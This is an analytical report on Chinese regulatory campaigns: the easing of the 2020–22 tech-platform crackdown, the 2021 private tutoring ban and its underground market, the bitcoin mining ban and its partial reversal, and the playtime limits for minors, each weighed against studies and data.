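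COVID controls make it very hard to isolate the campaign's economic effect. Lockdowns stopped people from working and spending while regulators were restraining the platforms, and a property crisis was also under way. Growth recovered to 5.4% in 2023, but the government had abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, so we can't attribute the recovery to gentler treatment of the platforms. We also don't know whether Beijing would have eased the campaign without the pandemic.

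Beijing's pandemic policy shows that the economic slowdown did not force it to ease the campaign. In April 2022 the Politburo promised to support the platforms in the same statement that reaffirmed zero-COVID, which was damaging the economy far more than the platform campaign was. It kept zero-COVID for another seven months. The leaders could evidently tolerate a severe slowdown for a policy they considered essential, and by 2022 they no longer considered further punishment of the platforms essential.

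### Had the campaign met its goals?

Officials attributed the easing to the platforms' compliance. In January 2023 they declared the restructuring of financial businesses at Ant and 13 other large platforms basically complete, according to Global Times' *Rectification of financial businesses of 14 platforms including Ant Group basically completed* (2023). By then Ant, Alibaba and Didi had largely done what regulators asked.

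But Liu He's committee had called for an early finish ten months before that announcement, when much of the work was still incomplete. If the goals alone had determined the timing, Beijing would have had no reason to hurry. The declaration of success is weak evidence, because a government that wanted to stop for other reasons would also have made it. The explanation works better for individual companies, since regulators kept Didi and Ant waiting until they had complied.

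The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic*, a commentary from early 2023, argues, like Creemers, that the new approach would last, and found no evidence that any department planned to repeal its measures. On this view, the disruptive stage ended because the new rules and enforcement bodies were in place. This explains well what survived, but not why the leadership wanted to finish in the week when share prices collapsed.

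### Did the United States and generative AI make the companies useful again?

Generative AI cannot have started the easing, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after Liu He's meeting. The American export controls on advanced chips, which threatened China's ability to train large models, also came after the meeting, in October 2022.

Broader rivalry with the United States was already a consideration. The March 2022 committee wanted platforms to become more competitive internationally, and in May Liu He urged them to join major national science and technology projects. American regulators were also threatening to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges over access to their audits. *China signals easing of tech squeeze in bid to lift economy*, a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, described talks on an audit deal that Beijing hoped to sign that year. Still,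 Chinese officials had praised the platforms' importance throughout the campaign, so similar praise in 2022 does not prove a change of mind.

ChatGPT is a much more plausible explanation for what happened later. In April 2023 the CAC proposed rules that would have required AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars objected publicly, and Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. The final version, issued in July, was considerably softer. The February 2025 meeting, which DeepSeek's founder attended, also fits this explanation.

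Fear of a market collapse and a slump probably determined when Beijing eased its campaign. The progress regulators had already made made it politically easier to stop, and competition in AI then gave the leadership a reason to keep courting companies it had recently been punishing.

### What Beijing kept

The government lifted the freeze on game approvals and the ban on Didi's new users, and it dropped the draft on game spending. It kept the data security and personal information laws, the security reviews before foreign listings, the Platform Guidelines, SAMR's larger antitrust bureau and merger control. In the first half of 2026, SAMR allowed Tencent to buy the audio company Ximalaya only on conditions, according to *7家平台被罚超35亿* (马, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai.

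SAMR has used these powers heavily in 2026. In April it fined seven platforms a total of 3.597 billion yuan for failing to check food sellers' licences, Xinhua reported in *China fines 7 e-commerce platforms 3.597 bln yuan* (2026). It also stopped them from adding new cake shops for three to nine months. In June it published draft rules against excessive subsidies in food delivery. Yin's *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (2026) described the rules as a response to price wars.

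On 25 July SAMR penalized the travel company Trip.com for forcing hotels into exclusive contracts, much as Alibaba had done with merchants, and for dictating their prices. The penalty was 5.179 billion yuan, including confiscated gains, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). The fine alone was 7.5% of Trip.com's turnover in China, compared with 4% for Alibaba and 3% for Meituan, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *A Costly Trip*. SAMR had received the complaints in 2025, so it took at most about a year and a half to decide, whereas JD.com's complaint against Alibaba had waited more than five years. In September SAMR's Beijing branch opened investigations into four more travel businesses, including units of Alibaba and Meituan, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Meituan units in trouble*.

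China's economy was slowing in 2026 too, so these cases suggest that a weak economy does not always make Beijing lenient. In 2022 the leadership worried that frightened investors were hurting growth, but by 2026 it was worried about "involution", its term for price competition so intense that it destroys profits and quality, and it expected tighter enforcement to help. So far the new cases look more like the regular supervision that the Politburo promised in 2022 than a second campaign, because SAMR has investigated specific conduct and the other regulators have not all joined in.

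### Carnegie's four eras of AI policy

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy into four eras and place the easing within a longer cycle. In their account, Beijing uses technology to drive growth when it feels behind and tightens control when it feels strong.

| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth around 6.5% | Heavy investment and little regulation |
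| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Action against platforms and rules on algorithms |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT and chip controls | Slow growth and high youth unemployment | Looser rules and more attention to development |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Still weak | Promotion of AI together with some new controls |

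They regard the present era as unusual because, for the first time since 2017, technological confidence and economic growth point in opposite directions. But they describe the Go-Go era as a time when growth was healthy and China felt behind, so the two had already diverged, and policy then was permissive. This suggests that confidence may matter more than growth, in which case policy would now lean towards control. There is some sign of that at DeepSeek, where authorities reportedly screen potential investors and some employees have given up their passports.

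The eras also overlap somewhat. Liu He promised relief to the platforms in March 2022, the same month that the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. Its rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, after the crackdown had supposedly ended. Content regulators and financial regulators were clearly working to different timetables.

If the cycle is real, a severe restriction on a valuable technology might last two or three years. That estimate rests on a single completed crackdown, in which individual measures lasted from nine months, for the freeze on game approvals, to eighteen, for the ban on new Didi registrations. The cycle would also imply that a restriction lasts as long as the conditions that made it tolerable to the government. Companies that expect those conditions to change have good reason to keep their staff and wait.

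Each round of regulation also leaves the state better equipped for the next. During the crackdown, the CAC built a registry of recommendation algorithms, which it later adapted for generative AI. It registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Beijing could therefore impose a new restriction faster than it did in 2020, but the restriction would be harder to keep in place if a foreign competitor pulled ahead, as OpenAI did in 2022.

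## Did China's ban on private tutoring end private tutoring?

Alibaba and Didi stayed in business throughout the platform campaign because Beijing wanted them to. The 2021 tutoring ban is a better test of whether the Chinese state can halt an industry, because Beijing wanted to stop for-profit companies from teaching the school curriculum. The ban wrecked the companies' main business within months, but parents kept paying for lessons, and many teachers kept giving them where officials were unlikely to look.

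### What the government banned

A Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved the policy on 21 May 2021, according to the Education Ministry's published answers to reporters. The full text appeared on 24 July as *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training* (2021), issued by the General Offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council. Chinese officials call the policy "double reduction" because it aimed to reduce both homework and tutoring. The policy promised families noticeable relief within one year and clear results within three.

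The policy covered grades 1 to 9, the years of compulsory schooling. China Daily's *Wide-ranging guideline to rein in tutoring sector* (2021) reported that local authorities could no longer approve new companies to teach school subjects to children in these grades, and that existing companies had to register as non-profits or stop. Tutoring companies could not raise money from the public, and listed companies could not invest in them.

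*Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists the other restrictions. Tutoring companies could not teach school subjects at weekends or during holidays, and in-person classes on weekdays had to end by 8:30 p.m. They could not advertise or set homework, and they could collect at most three months' fees, or 5,000 yuan, in advance. Regulators could monitor their bank accounts. A company that converted to a non-profit could keep teaching, but it lost its investors and could no longer teach school subjects at its busiest times.

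The government left two large areas open. Companies could still teach art, music, sport and practical skills for profit, and the policy encouraged this. Most of the restrictions did not apply to tutoring for senior high school students. In March 2025 China still had more than 6,000 tutoring institutions for that age group, and over 2,000 of them were for-profit. Schools were supposed to replace some of the lost tutoring by keeping pupils later and helping them with their homework.

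Chinese governments had been trying to lighten pupils' workload since 1988, with little success. This failure is often explained by the earlier rules being vague and hard to monitor. This time the government set numerical limits. O'Brien and Li argue that local officials obey the orders whose results their superiors can measure, and if they are right, the limits should have improved compliance. But officials could count registered companies far more easily than lessons.

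The government wanted to relieve tired children, but analysts quoted by The Wire China thought it also hoped to reduce inequality, raise the birth rate and shore up the party's legitimacy. The industry was large, but estimates of its size ranged from $100 billion to $300 billion, so nobody seems to have measured it well even when it was legal.

### What happened to New Oriental and TAL

Shares in the leading tutoring companies fell by about 60% on the day of the announcement. By November around two-thirds of Beijing's tutoring institutions had reportedly closed, compared with just over 20% of Shanghai's, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *China launches education industry reforms* (2021). A year after the announcement, the Education Ministry said that the number of registered institutions had fallen by more than 90%, that the rest had all become non-profits,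 and that their average fees were down 40%.

The two best-known companies, New Oriental and TAL Education, survived. TAL stopped teaching school subjects to children in grades 1 to 9 in mainland China at the end of 2021, and its revenue fell by 76.8% in the following financial year. It turned to enrichment classes and tablets loaded with lessons. New Oriental dismissed about 60,000 people. It kept its courses for older students and students preparing to study abroad, expanded its non-academic classes, and started selling farm produce through livestreams. One of its English teachers, Dong Yuhui, became a celebrity in 2022 for teaching vocabulary during these livestreams.

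New Oriental's revenue for the year to May 2024 was about $4.3 billion, slightly more than in the last financial year before the ban. TAL recovered more slowly, and its revenue in the year to February 2025 was still about half its earlier peak. Firms with enough cash and a well-known brand found other lines of business to replace the one the state had closed, but smaller tutoring companies had fewer resources to do the same.

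### What the vacancy and registration data show

*Biting the hand that teaches* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Comparative Economics*) provides the best estimate of the economic damage, using national datasets of online job postings and company registrations. Within four months of the policy, job postings by tutoring-related firms fell by 89%. New registrations of such firms fell by 50%, and the number leaving the register tripled.

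These national figures alone do not show that the policy was the cause. The ban covered every city, so Huang and colleagues had no city without it for comparison. They used difference-in-differences to compare cities by their number of school-age children, since a city with more children had a larger tutoring market to lose. For every additional 10,000 children, about 2% more, a city lost 50 more education-related job openings a month, or 2.2%. It also had 2.8% fewer new firms and 0.8% more closures.

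The pandemic is a less likely explanation for the collapse than it was for the platforms' troubles. Education companies' share of all job postings fell sharply just after the announcement, and a general hiring slump would not have reduced it. Postings and new registrations were still low at the end of 2022, so the collapse was more than a brief panic.

Huang and colleagues then scaled their estimates up to the whole country, using what their summary, *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (2025), describes as back-of-the-envelope calculations. They estimated a loss of more than 3 million job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) in value-added tax over 18 months. The journal abstract calls the first figure "job losses", but the data are on vacancies, and a company that stops advertising has not necessarily dismissed anyone. The lost tax was less than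 the fine on Alibaba alone, so it probably did not seriously deter the leadership.

Arts and sports training also shrank, even though the policy had encouraged it. Including these businesses roughly doubled the estimated damage to the sector. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the decline to shared ownership, because many entrepreneurs ran both academic and non-academic classes. A business that relied on income from maths classes to pay its rent might have had to close its painting classes too. The government could evidently shut down one activity much faster than it could get the same people to expand another.

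Neither dataset could have detected informal teaching. A teacher who tutors four pupils at home does not register a company, and she finds pupils through their parents, without advertising. From December 2022, regulators also told job websites to remove tutoring advertisements, so postings would have stayed low even if hiring had recovered. The study therefore measures the destruction of the formal industry well, but not how much tutoring children received.

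Even the number of closed institutions is uncertain. Liu and colleagues counted private tutoring institutions listed on Gaode, a popular Chinese map app, and found little reduction during the years of the policy. Map listings can be out of date, and the count may include art schools and centres for older students. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the ministry's 90% figure unless many institutions changed what they were registered to teach and stayed where they were.

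### How tutoring went underground

Within months of the ban, people were selling lessons as "consulting" or "home economics", according to Zhang and Zhou's *Chinese government to crack down on underground private tutoring market*, which also reported that the ministry had promised to close these loopholes. In January 2022 the ministry told local authorities to look for school subjects hidden in "thinking training courses", household services and winter camps, and to blacklist offenders, according to Xinhua's *China reiterates implementation of 'double reduction' policy* (2022).

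In December 2022 the Education Ministry and eleven other departments acknowledged in a guideline that hidden tutoring had "to some extent undermined" the reform, according to Sixth Tone's *China Is Cracking Down on 'Hidden' Tutoring Schools* (2022). The ministry had found as many as 3,000 firms giving illegal lessons in a single quarter of that year. The departments told local officials to search housing compounds, hotels and cafés, and set June 2024 as the deadline for ending the practice. According to Zou's *Mechanism targets lessons after school* (2022), they also banned advertisements for live-in and one-to-one tutors and told housekeeping agencies not to offer any "home tutoring".

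This admission is strong evidence because the departments had good reason to claim success. The figure of 3,000 firms is harder to interpret because it includes only those that inspectors caught, and a tutor working alone is much harder to catch than a firm.

Officials enforced the ban in waves, as is usual with campaigns. On 28 June 2023 officials in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, raided 77 institutions, many of them in hotels and apartment buildings, according to Bloomberg's *China's $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023). Fujian province mobilized neighbourhood committees to inspect tutoring and asked the public to report it. Jiangsu had reduced its tutoring firms from nearly 9,000 to 205, but it was starting another crackdown on classes disguised as housekeeping or consulting.

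Tutoring has continued since then under new disguises. The ministry's list of 20 prohibitions for schools, published in March 2026, now bars teachers from charging parents through livestream tips and paid online content, United Daily News reported. In June the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao described tutoring businesses that had come back as after-school care in Tai'an, a smaller city in Shandong province. Parents dropped off and collected their children outside an ordinary block of shops and flats.

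### Who could still pay

Tutoring became more expensive when it went underground. Tutors who had taught large classes for the big companies now taught small groups or single pupils to avoid detection, and they raised their fees to make up for having fewer pupils. One mother in Shanghai told Bloomberg in 2023 that she was spending 50% more on in-person sessions. Another said the price of her son's maths class had nearly doubled to 300 yuan, about $42. Annual fees in cities such as Shanghai could easily exceed 100,000 yuan. Legal online classes cost far less, but middle-class parents worried that they provided too little supervision.

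These interviews were with a handful of fairly well-off families in rich cities. Liu and colleagues provide much broader evidence from an online survey of 10,120 mothers in late 2023. The mothers reported their children's tutoring, spending and class ranking for each year from 2019 to 2023. To measure enforcement, the researchers counted official documents and news articles in each city that mentioned inspections, undercover visits, blacklists, violations or public disclosures under the policy.

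Stricter enforcement of the ban was associated with more tutoring. Families elsewhere were 2 to 6.6 percentage points more likely to use tutoring than families in the most lightly enforced cities, and they spent 18% to 62% more on it. Individual lessons accounted for most of the increase. Liu and colleagues think enforcement made parents anxious, so they turned to the kind of teaching officials found hardest to police. In the most strictly enforced cities, participation rose by only 3 points, perhaps because very intense policing had made tutors hard to find.

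This result may have cause and effect backwards, because officials may inspect more, and newspapers may report more, in cities where illegal tutoring is already growing. The survey also relies on mothers' memories of spending four years earlier, and it has only two years of data from before the policy, one of them the first year of the pandemic. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

We also can't tell from the comparison whether tutoring fell nationwide, because the lightly enforced cities had the ban too. The raw survey answers help a little, since participation among surveyed children in grades 1 to 9 rose between 2019 and 2023. Some of this was in art and sport, which remained legal, but a near-total end to tutoring would surely have shown up in the answers.

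Poorer families lost the most. Households in the bottom quarter by income did not use more tutoring or spend more, and their children fell in the class rankings. Parents in this group spent more time helping with schoolwork, and more of the mothers took jobs. The policy had no measurable effect on the average child's ranking.

After the ban, some parents needed connections as well as money to get a tutor. In Zuo and He's *China's education reforms were meant to lower costs*, Tan Biao, whose son lived in a rural county in Guangdong, said she had no way to find a tutor and could not have afforded one anyway. Most of the local services had closed overnight, and most of those that survived operated in secret. The ban was meant to narrow the gap between rich and poor, but it made tutoring more of a privilege.

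Smaller interview studies found much the same. *Purposes and Effects on English Language Learning Participants* (Baumber, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on 30 interviews with parents, students and teachers, found a growing black market, more anxious parents and serious damage to private teachers' livelihoods. Thirty interviews can't show how common these effects were, but they make it less likely that the survey's results are an artefact of its enforcement index.

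### Did Beijing change its mind?

In August 2024 the State Council issued a directive to encourage spending on services, including education and training. Investors had been hoping for a reversal of the ban, and the South China Morning Post treated how much private tutoring was happening openly as a sign that the official stance had softened. Trivium China's *False hope* (2024) disagreed, pointing out that the directive supported subjects such as art and music, which double reduction had never banned. It argued that the black market thrived because small, scattered tutors were difficult and expensive to regulate, and that large publicly traded companies like TAL could not operate the same way.

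Later documents support Trivium China's reading of the policy. In 2024 Shanghai's city government promised to protect training companies' legal rights and encouraged them to offer more varied courses, but kept strict control of tutoring in school subjects. In December 2026 the party and the State Council issued new opinions on basic education, again telling officials to strictly control academic tutoring and regulate the rest. Beijing has kept the ban for more than five years, much longer than its freeze on game approvals or its suspension of Didi.

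The high cost of policing, which is Trivium China's explanation, explains why tutoring survived everywhere but not why some cities became less strict over time. Liu and colleagues report that local officials took the policy very seriously at first, but that some grew less vigilant as the shock wore off. In early 2024 the central government had to issue another notice demanding vigorous enforcement. This looks like ordinary local non-compliance. Tracking down retired teachers who tutor in housing estates is tedious and annoys parents, and officials get little credit for it once the number of registered companies has fallen.

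It is harder to judge how determined the leadership was to end private tutoring. It could have punished parents for hiring tutors or assigned far more police to enforcement, but it chose not to. Perhaps it was willing to tolerate a hidden market of small tutors once large companies and foreign shareholders were out of compulsory education. The policy largely worked if its main aim was to curb what the leadership called the "disorderly expansion of capital", but the evidence suggests that it mostly failed to reduce families' costs and children's workload, which the *Opinions* stated as goals.

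### Why the demand survived

The ban destroyed the corporate tutoring industry but not the demand for tutoring. Large companies needed licences, investors, advertising and classrooms, all of which the state could cut off with a few orders. It can't stop individual tutors the same way, because they need only a room and a few parents who trust them. Millions of people in China can teach school mathematics, including schoolteachers who need extra income.

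Parents still had the same reason to pay for tutoring. More than 10 million students a year take the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, and their scores largely determine which university admits them. Before that, exams at about age fifteen decide who enters an academic senior high school. A separate 2019 policy required each region to fix the share of pupils it would send to these schools, which worried many parents before double reduction began. Because double reduction cut homework and legal tutoring, families that could still find a tutor may have gained an even bigger advantage over others.

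South Korea tried a milder restriction, curfews on cram schools, with similar results. *Priced In or Bet On?* (2026), a paper on housing in Seoul, cites research showing that the curfews reduced neither the hours nor the money that students spent on tutoring. It also cites a 2025 study that found China's ban raised house prices in districts with good schools. Some of the competition apparently moved from tutoring to property, where poorer families are at an even greater disadvantage.

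Tutoring may still have declined in some places. Alice Fang, a mother in Shanghai, said in late 2026 that open group classes had become much less common, according to VietNamNet's *Dạy thêm trái phép gia tăng sau 5 năm*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report. But she still hired a tutor at weekends, and found tutors through other parents and through brokers who waited outside the school gates. Others advertised by phone and text message. The education researcher Xiong Bingqi argued in the same report that raids and bans would only push tutoring further out of sight unless the government dealt with parents' reasons for wanting it.

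The December 2026 opinions call for more places at academic senior high schools and better tutoring within schools, and they forbid officials to judge schools and teachers by how many top exam scorers they produce. These measures could reduce demand for private tutoring, which raids cannot do. But they will take years to have much effect, and parents have little reason to stop paying for lessons while university places still depend on exam scores.

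## Why do banned or restricted activities return?

Hidden tutoring is hard to count, so it is hard to say how much survived. The effects of two other Chinese restrictions are easier to measure. The government banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and analysts outside the country can estimate how much computing power miners there use. Since 2019 it has limited how long children may play online games, and game software logs playing time automatically.

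### The mining ban of 2021

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle by repeated guessing. The winner adds a batch of transactions to a public ledger and collects new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the network's total computing power, or hashrate. Analysts measure hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners look for places where it is cheap.

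For years the cheapest places to mine bitcoin were often in China. *Is China's Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining's emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?* (Mellor, 2021) reported that China mined around two-thirds of the world's bitcoin in 2020, using about 86 terawatt-hours of electricity. By July 2021 its share of mining power had dropped from three-quarters to under half.

The Chinese government banned cryptocurrency mining in June 2021. In September, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and ten other departments issued a notice on enforcement. According to the English summary on gov.cn, they prohibited new projects and any financial support for them, and forbade power companies to supply miners. When higher authorities assessed how well local governments saved energy, they would also consider whether those governments had kept out new projects.

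In November the NDRC said it would next target industrial-scale mines and state-owned bodies that mined cryptocurrency, according to Caixin Global's *China Sketches Out Next Phase in Crypto Mining Crackdown* (2021). Ouyang (2021) reported in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* that the NDRC was also considering punitive electricity prices for miners who paid household rates.

After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, the worldwide hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By late December it had climbed to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, as miners moved their machines abroad. The United States gained the most, and Kazakhstan briefly hosted 18% of the network. Beijing wanted to save energy and limit financial risk at home, so moving the machines abroad served its aims nearly as well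 as scrapping them.

### Was the fall to zero real?

The Cambridge centre recorded no Bitcoin mining in China in July and August 2021. In September it recorded 30 EH/s there, 22.3% of the world total and second only to the United States. Nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month, so some mining had probably continued undetected through July and August.

The jump probably came from the way the centre locates miners. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards. A pool can see the internet address from which each member connects, and several pools gave the centre aggregated location data. A miner who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy appears to be wherever the proxy is. The same map placed 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, where the centre knew of no meaningful mining.

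The centre's figures imply that the world total rose by only about 16 EH/s between August and September. Even if all of that increase had been in China, it would account for only about half of China's recorded gain. The rest must have come from machines that the map had shown in other countries in August. A few miners may have brought their equipment home, but it is much more likely that the machines had been in China all along. The centre thinks miners first hid behind foreign proxies and then switched to local ones as they grew more confident. Local proxies are also more profitable, because a slow connection can make a miner lose a reward.

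The ban still shut down a lot of mining. The worldwide total fell, which proxies cannot explain because they hide where a machine is, not whether it is running. The recorded zero therefore exaggerated a large but temporary fall.

### The return to about 14%

Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) estimated that China had 14.1% of global Bitcoin hashrate in October 2025, third behind the United States and Russia. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index estimates miners' locations using pool data, trade in mining machines and the spread of the software that runs them, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026).

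Machine sales are useful evidence because miners can't disguise them with a proxy, as they can their internet addresses. Reuters found that Canaan, a large manufacturer of Bitcoin mining machines, earned about 30% of its revenue in China in 2024, compared with about 3% in 2022. Some buyers may have sent their machines abroad, so mining in China may not have risen tenfold, but the larger share makes it unlikely that misleading internet addresses fully explain mining's apparent return.

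| Date | China's share | China (EH/s) | World (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 0% | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | 137 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | 188 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | 1,030 |
| First quarter 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | 1,066 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | 940 |

The first three rows use the Cambridge centre's data and the others use Hashrate Index's, with some totals calculated from the shares. The two sources use different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

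China's share of world mining has fallen, but the amount of mining there has grown. The world total was about 150 EH/s in January 2021, so even with three-quarters of it China would have had about 110 EH/s. It had more than that in late 2025, four years after the ban. Newer machines do far more calculations with the same electricity, though, so China may well have fewer machines than before. The ban did not stop mining in China, but it ended the country's dominance of the industry and probably cut the energy the industry used there.

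### Spare electricity and spare data centres

Nobody publishes a regional breakdown of China's hidden mining, but industry sources point to Xinjiang, in the far west, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025). A miner there said he had resumed mining at the end of 2024, according to a Reuters report relayed by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. He said that much of the region's energy could not be transmitted elsewhere, and that people were building new facilities wherever power was cheap.

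A power company earns nothing from electricity that nobody can use locally or send elsewhere. A cryptocurrency miner can set up next to the power station, buy the surplus, and switch off within moments if the grid runs short. The company gains a customer, and the local government may gain tax revenue or a better return on a plant it partly owns. Mining mostly undermines national goals, such as saving energy and preventing speculation, which county officials get little credit for advancing.

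Owners of half-empty data centres have a similar reason to accept miners, since they have already paid for the building, the cooling and the grid connection. A mining hall also looks much like any other data centre from outside. The September 2021 notice required officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, and banned anyone from promoting mining as part of the digital economy.

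In June 2022, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission gave every data-centre operator three weeks to check its own sites and customers for cryptocurrency mining and return a signed pledge not to mine. The city would enter the pledges in its public credit system and charge violators more for electricity. This approach probably works better in Shanghai, where power is expensive and a data centre can find other tenants, than in Xinjiang.

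Sometimes the state itself mines cryptocurrency. China's NDRC singled out state-owned bodies in 2021, which suggests that some of them had ignored the ban. In a more extreme case, Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose by about a fifth that quarter. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) attributes the rise to the state, which runs most of the country's mining on stranded power while cracking down on private miners who use the household grid.

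### What enforcement achieved in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Jack Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, wrote on social media that Bitcoin miners in Xinjiang were facing new scrutiny. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss at about 20 EH/s of computing power, roughly a seventh of China's estimated total and much less than early claims suggested.

Hashrate Index's estimates for China fell by about the same amount between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Low bitcoin prices are unlikely to explain that fall, because the worldwide total was still rising. They matter more for the later decline, since by mid-2026 bitcoin had lost about half its value and many miners around the world were switching off old machines. China's hashrate fell by 8% between the first and third quarters, while the world's fell by 12%. Philpot thinks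 enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing hidden mining. If so, the effect since the winter has been too small to make China's hashrate fall faster than the rest of the world's.

On 6 February 2026, China's central bank and seven other departments replaced the main 2021 notice on cryptocurrencies. In a law-firm commentary, *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, 廖 and 夏 (2026) note that speculation had picked up again since 2025 and that most of the new text repeats the old. Nearly five years after the original ban, the departments again ordered officials to find and close existing mines. They also forbade manufacturers to sell mining machines within China, according to ChainCatcher. That could work better than raids because the few large manufacturers are easy to find, but miners already own many machines and can buy others second-hand.

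Some Bitcoin miners seem to have made little effort to hide. *The Impact of China's Bitcoin Mining Crackdown on Waste Heat Utilization* (Miller, 2026), a short and thinly sourced report, describes a case in Qinghai province against miners who used waste heat from their machines to provide heating services.

### Did the limits on children's gaming work?

In November 2019 the government limited players under 18 to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Game companies have to identify each player, record their age and end the session when their time is up.

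*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 rule with data from Unity, an American company whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, logged by about 2.4 billion profiles over 22 weeks. There were more profiles than people in China, so many players must have had several. The data ended in mid-January 2020, before pandemic lockdowns could distort it.

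Zendle and colleagues defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of the week. Before the rule, 0.77% of profiles played this much in an average week, and afterwards 0.88% did. The odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high after the rule. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the change as practically important only if the odds at least doubled. They concluded that the rule had neither reduced heavy play nor made it meaningfully worse. Belgium, Russia and Sweden had larger increases over the same weeks without such a rule.

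Other checks gave similar results. Average playing time rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. The odds of heavy play also rose among 10,000 profiles that played in every week of the study, some of which may have used VPNs to appear abroad. When the researchers repeated the analysis around the stricter rule of September 2021, heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%.

The study's main weakness is that its data did not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2020. If the Unity games had a similar share, a rule that stopped every child from playing would have cut the average by about 0.1 hours a week. Adults could easily have offset that by playing more, since the average rose by 0.12 hours in one period and 0.22 hours in the other. The heavy-play measure is even less suited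 to the question because it would miss a child who went from three hours a day to one, and if few heavy players were children, no rule for children could have halved the total. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the missing ages but still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation, although their results are also consistent with a policy that considerably reduced children's play.

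The data also came from a single game engine, Unity, and Zendle and colleagues did not know how widely Chinese developers used it. Most of Unity's customers are small studios, but the largest companies were under the most pressure to comply.

The industry reported a very different result. Tencent said minors' share of playing time on its games in China had fallen to 0.7% by September 2021, the first month of the stricter rule. In late 2022 the China Game Industry Group Committee, the industry's official association, reported that over 75% of minors played less than three hours a week, and declared the gaming addiction problem basically solved.

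Both had reasons to report success. The freeze on game approvals had made companies keen to show they could be trusted. Tencent also can't count children who log in as adults, so a boy who plays on his grandmother's account drops out of the statistics on minors even if he plays as much as before. Zendle and colleagues found no surge in new accounts after the 2019 rule, but a child who borrows an existing account doesn't need to create a new one.

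Both sets of figures may be accurate. Tencent has the money and motive to check identities, and probably did reduce play on accounts registered to minors. The Unity data covered more than a million games, plausibly from tens of thousands of companies, many of which could not afford a reliable age check. Some children may have moved from Tencent's games to these smaller ones. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility but warn against inferring it from an increase as small as 1.14. The effect on how much Chinese children actually play remains unknown.

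### Conditions for evasion

Mining and gaming suggest five conditions that help people get around a ban: strong demand, easy concealment, many small operators, local officials who gain from the activity, and enforcement that fades. Most of these were also present in tutoring. China's ban on domestic cryptocurrency exchanges is a useful test because it held. If the same conditions were present there, they would do little to explain why people got around the other bans.

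| Condition | Mining | Children's gaming | Domestic exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Strong when bitcoin is expensive | Strong | Strong |
| Concealment | Fairly easy, with a proxy and a remote site | Easy, with a relative's account | Hard, because customers must find the exchange and pay it |
| Operators | Many, of all sizes | A few giants and thousands of small studios | Few of any size |
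| Local officials' gain | Income from spare power and buildings | Little | Probably modest |
| Enforcement | Campaigns, sometimes years apart | Constant at large firms, weaker elsewhere | Routine checks by banks and payment firms |

An exchange lets customers buy and sell cryptocurrencies and usually holds their money while they trade. China banned domestic exchanges in 2017, and large ones have not openly returned. In September 2021, ten departments also declared it illegal for overseas exchanges to serve Chinese residents online, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten rules on virtual currency trading, speculation* (2021). The departments also targeted staff in China who did marketing, settlement or technical work for those exchanges, Chen (2021) reported in *Virtual currencies in the crosshairs of authorities*.

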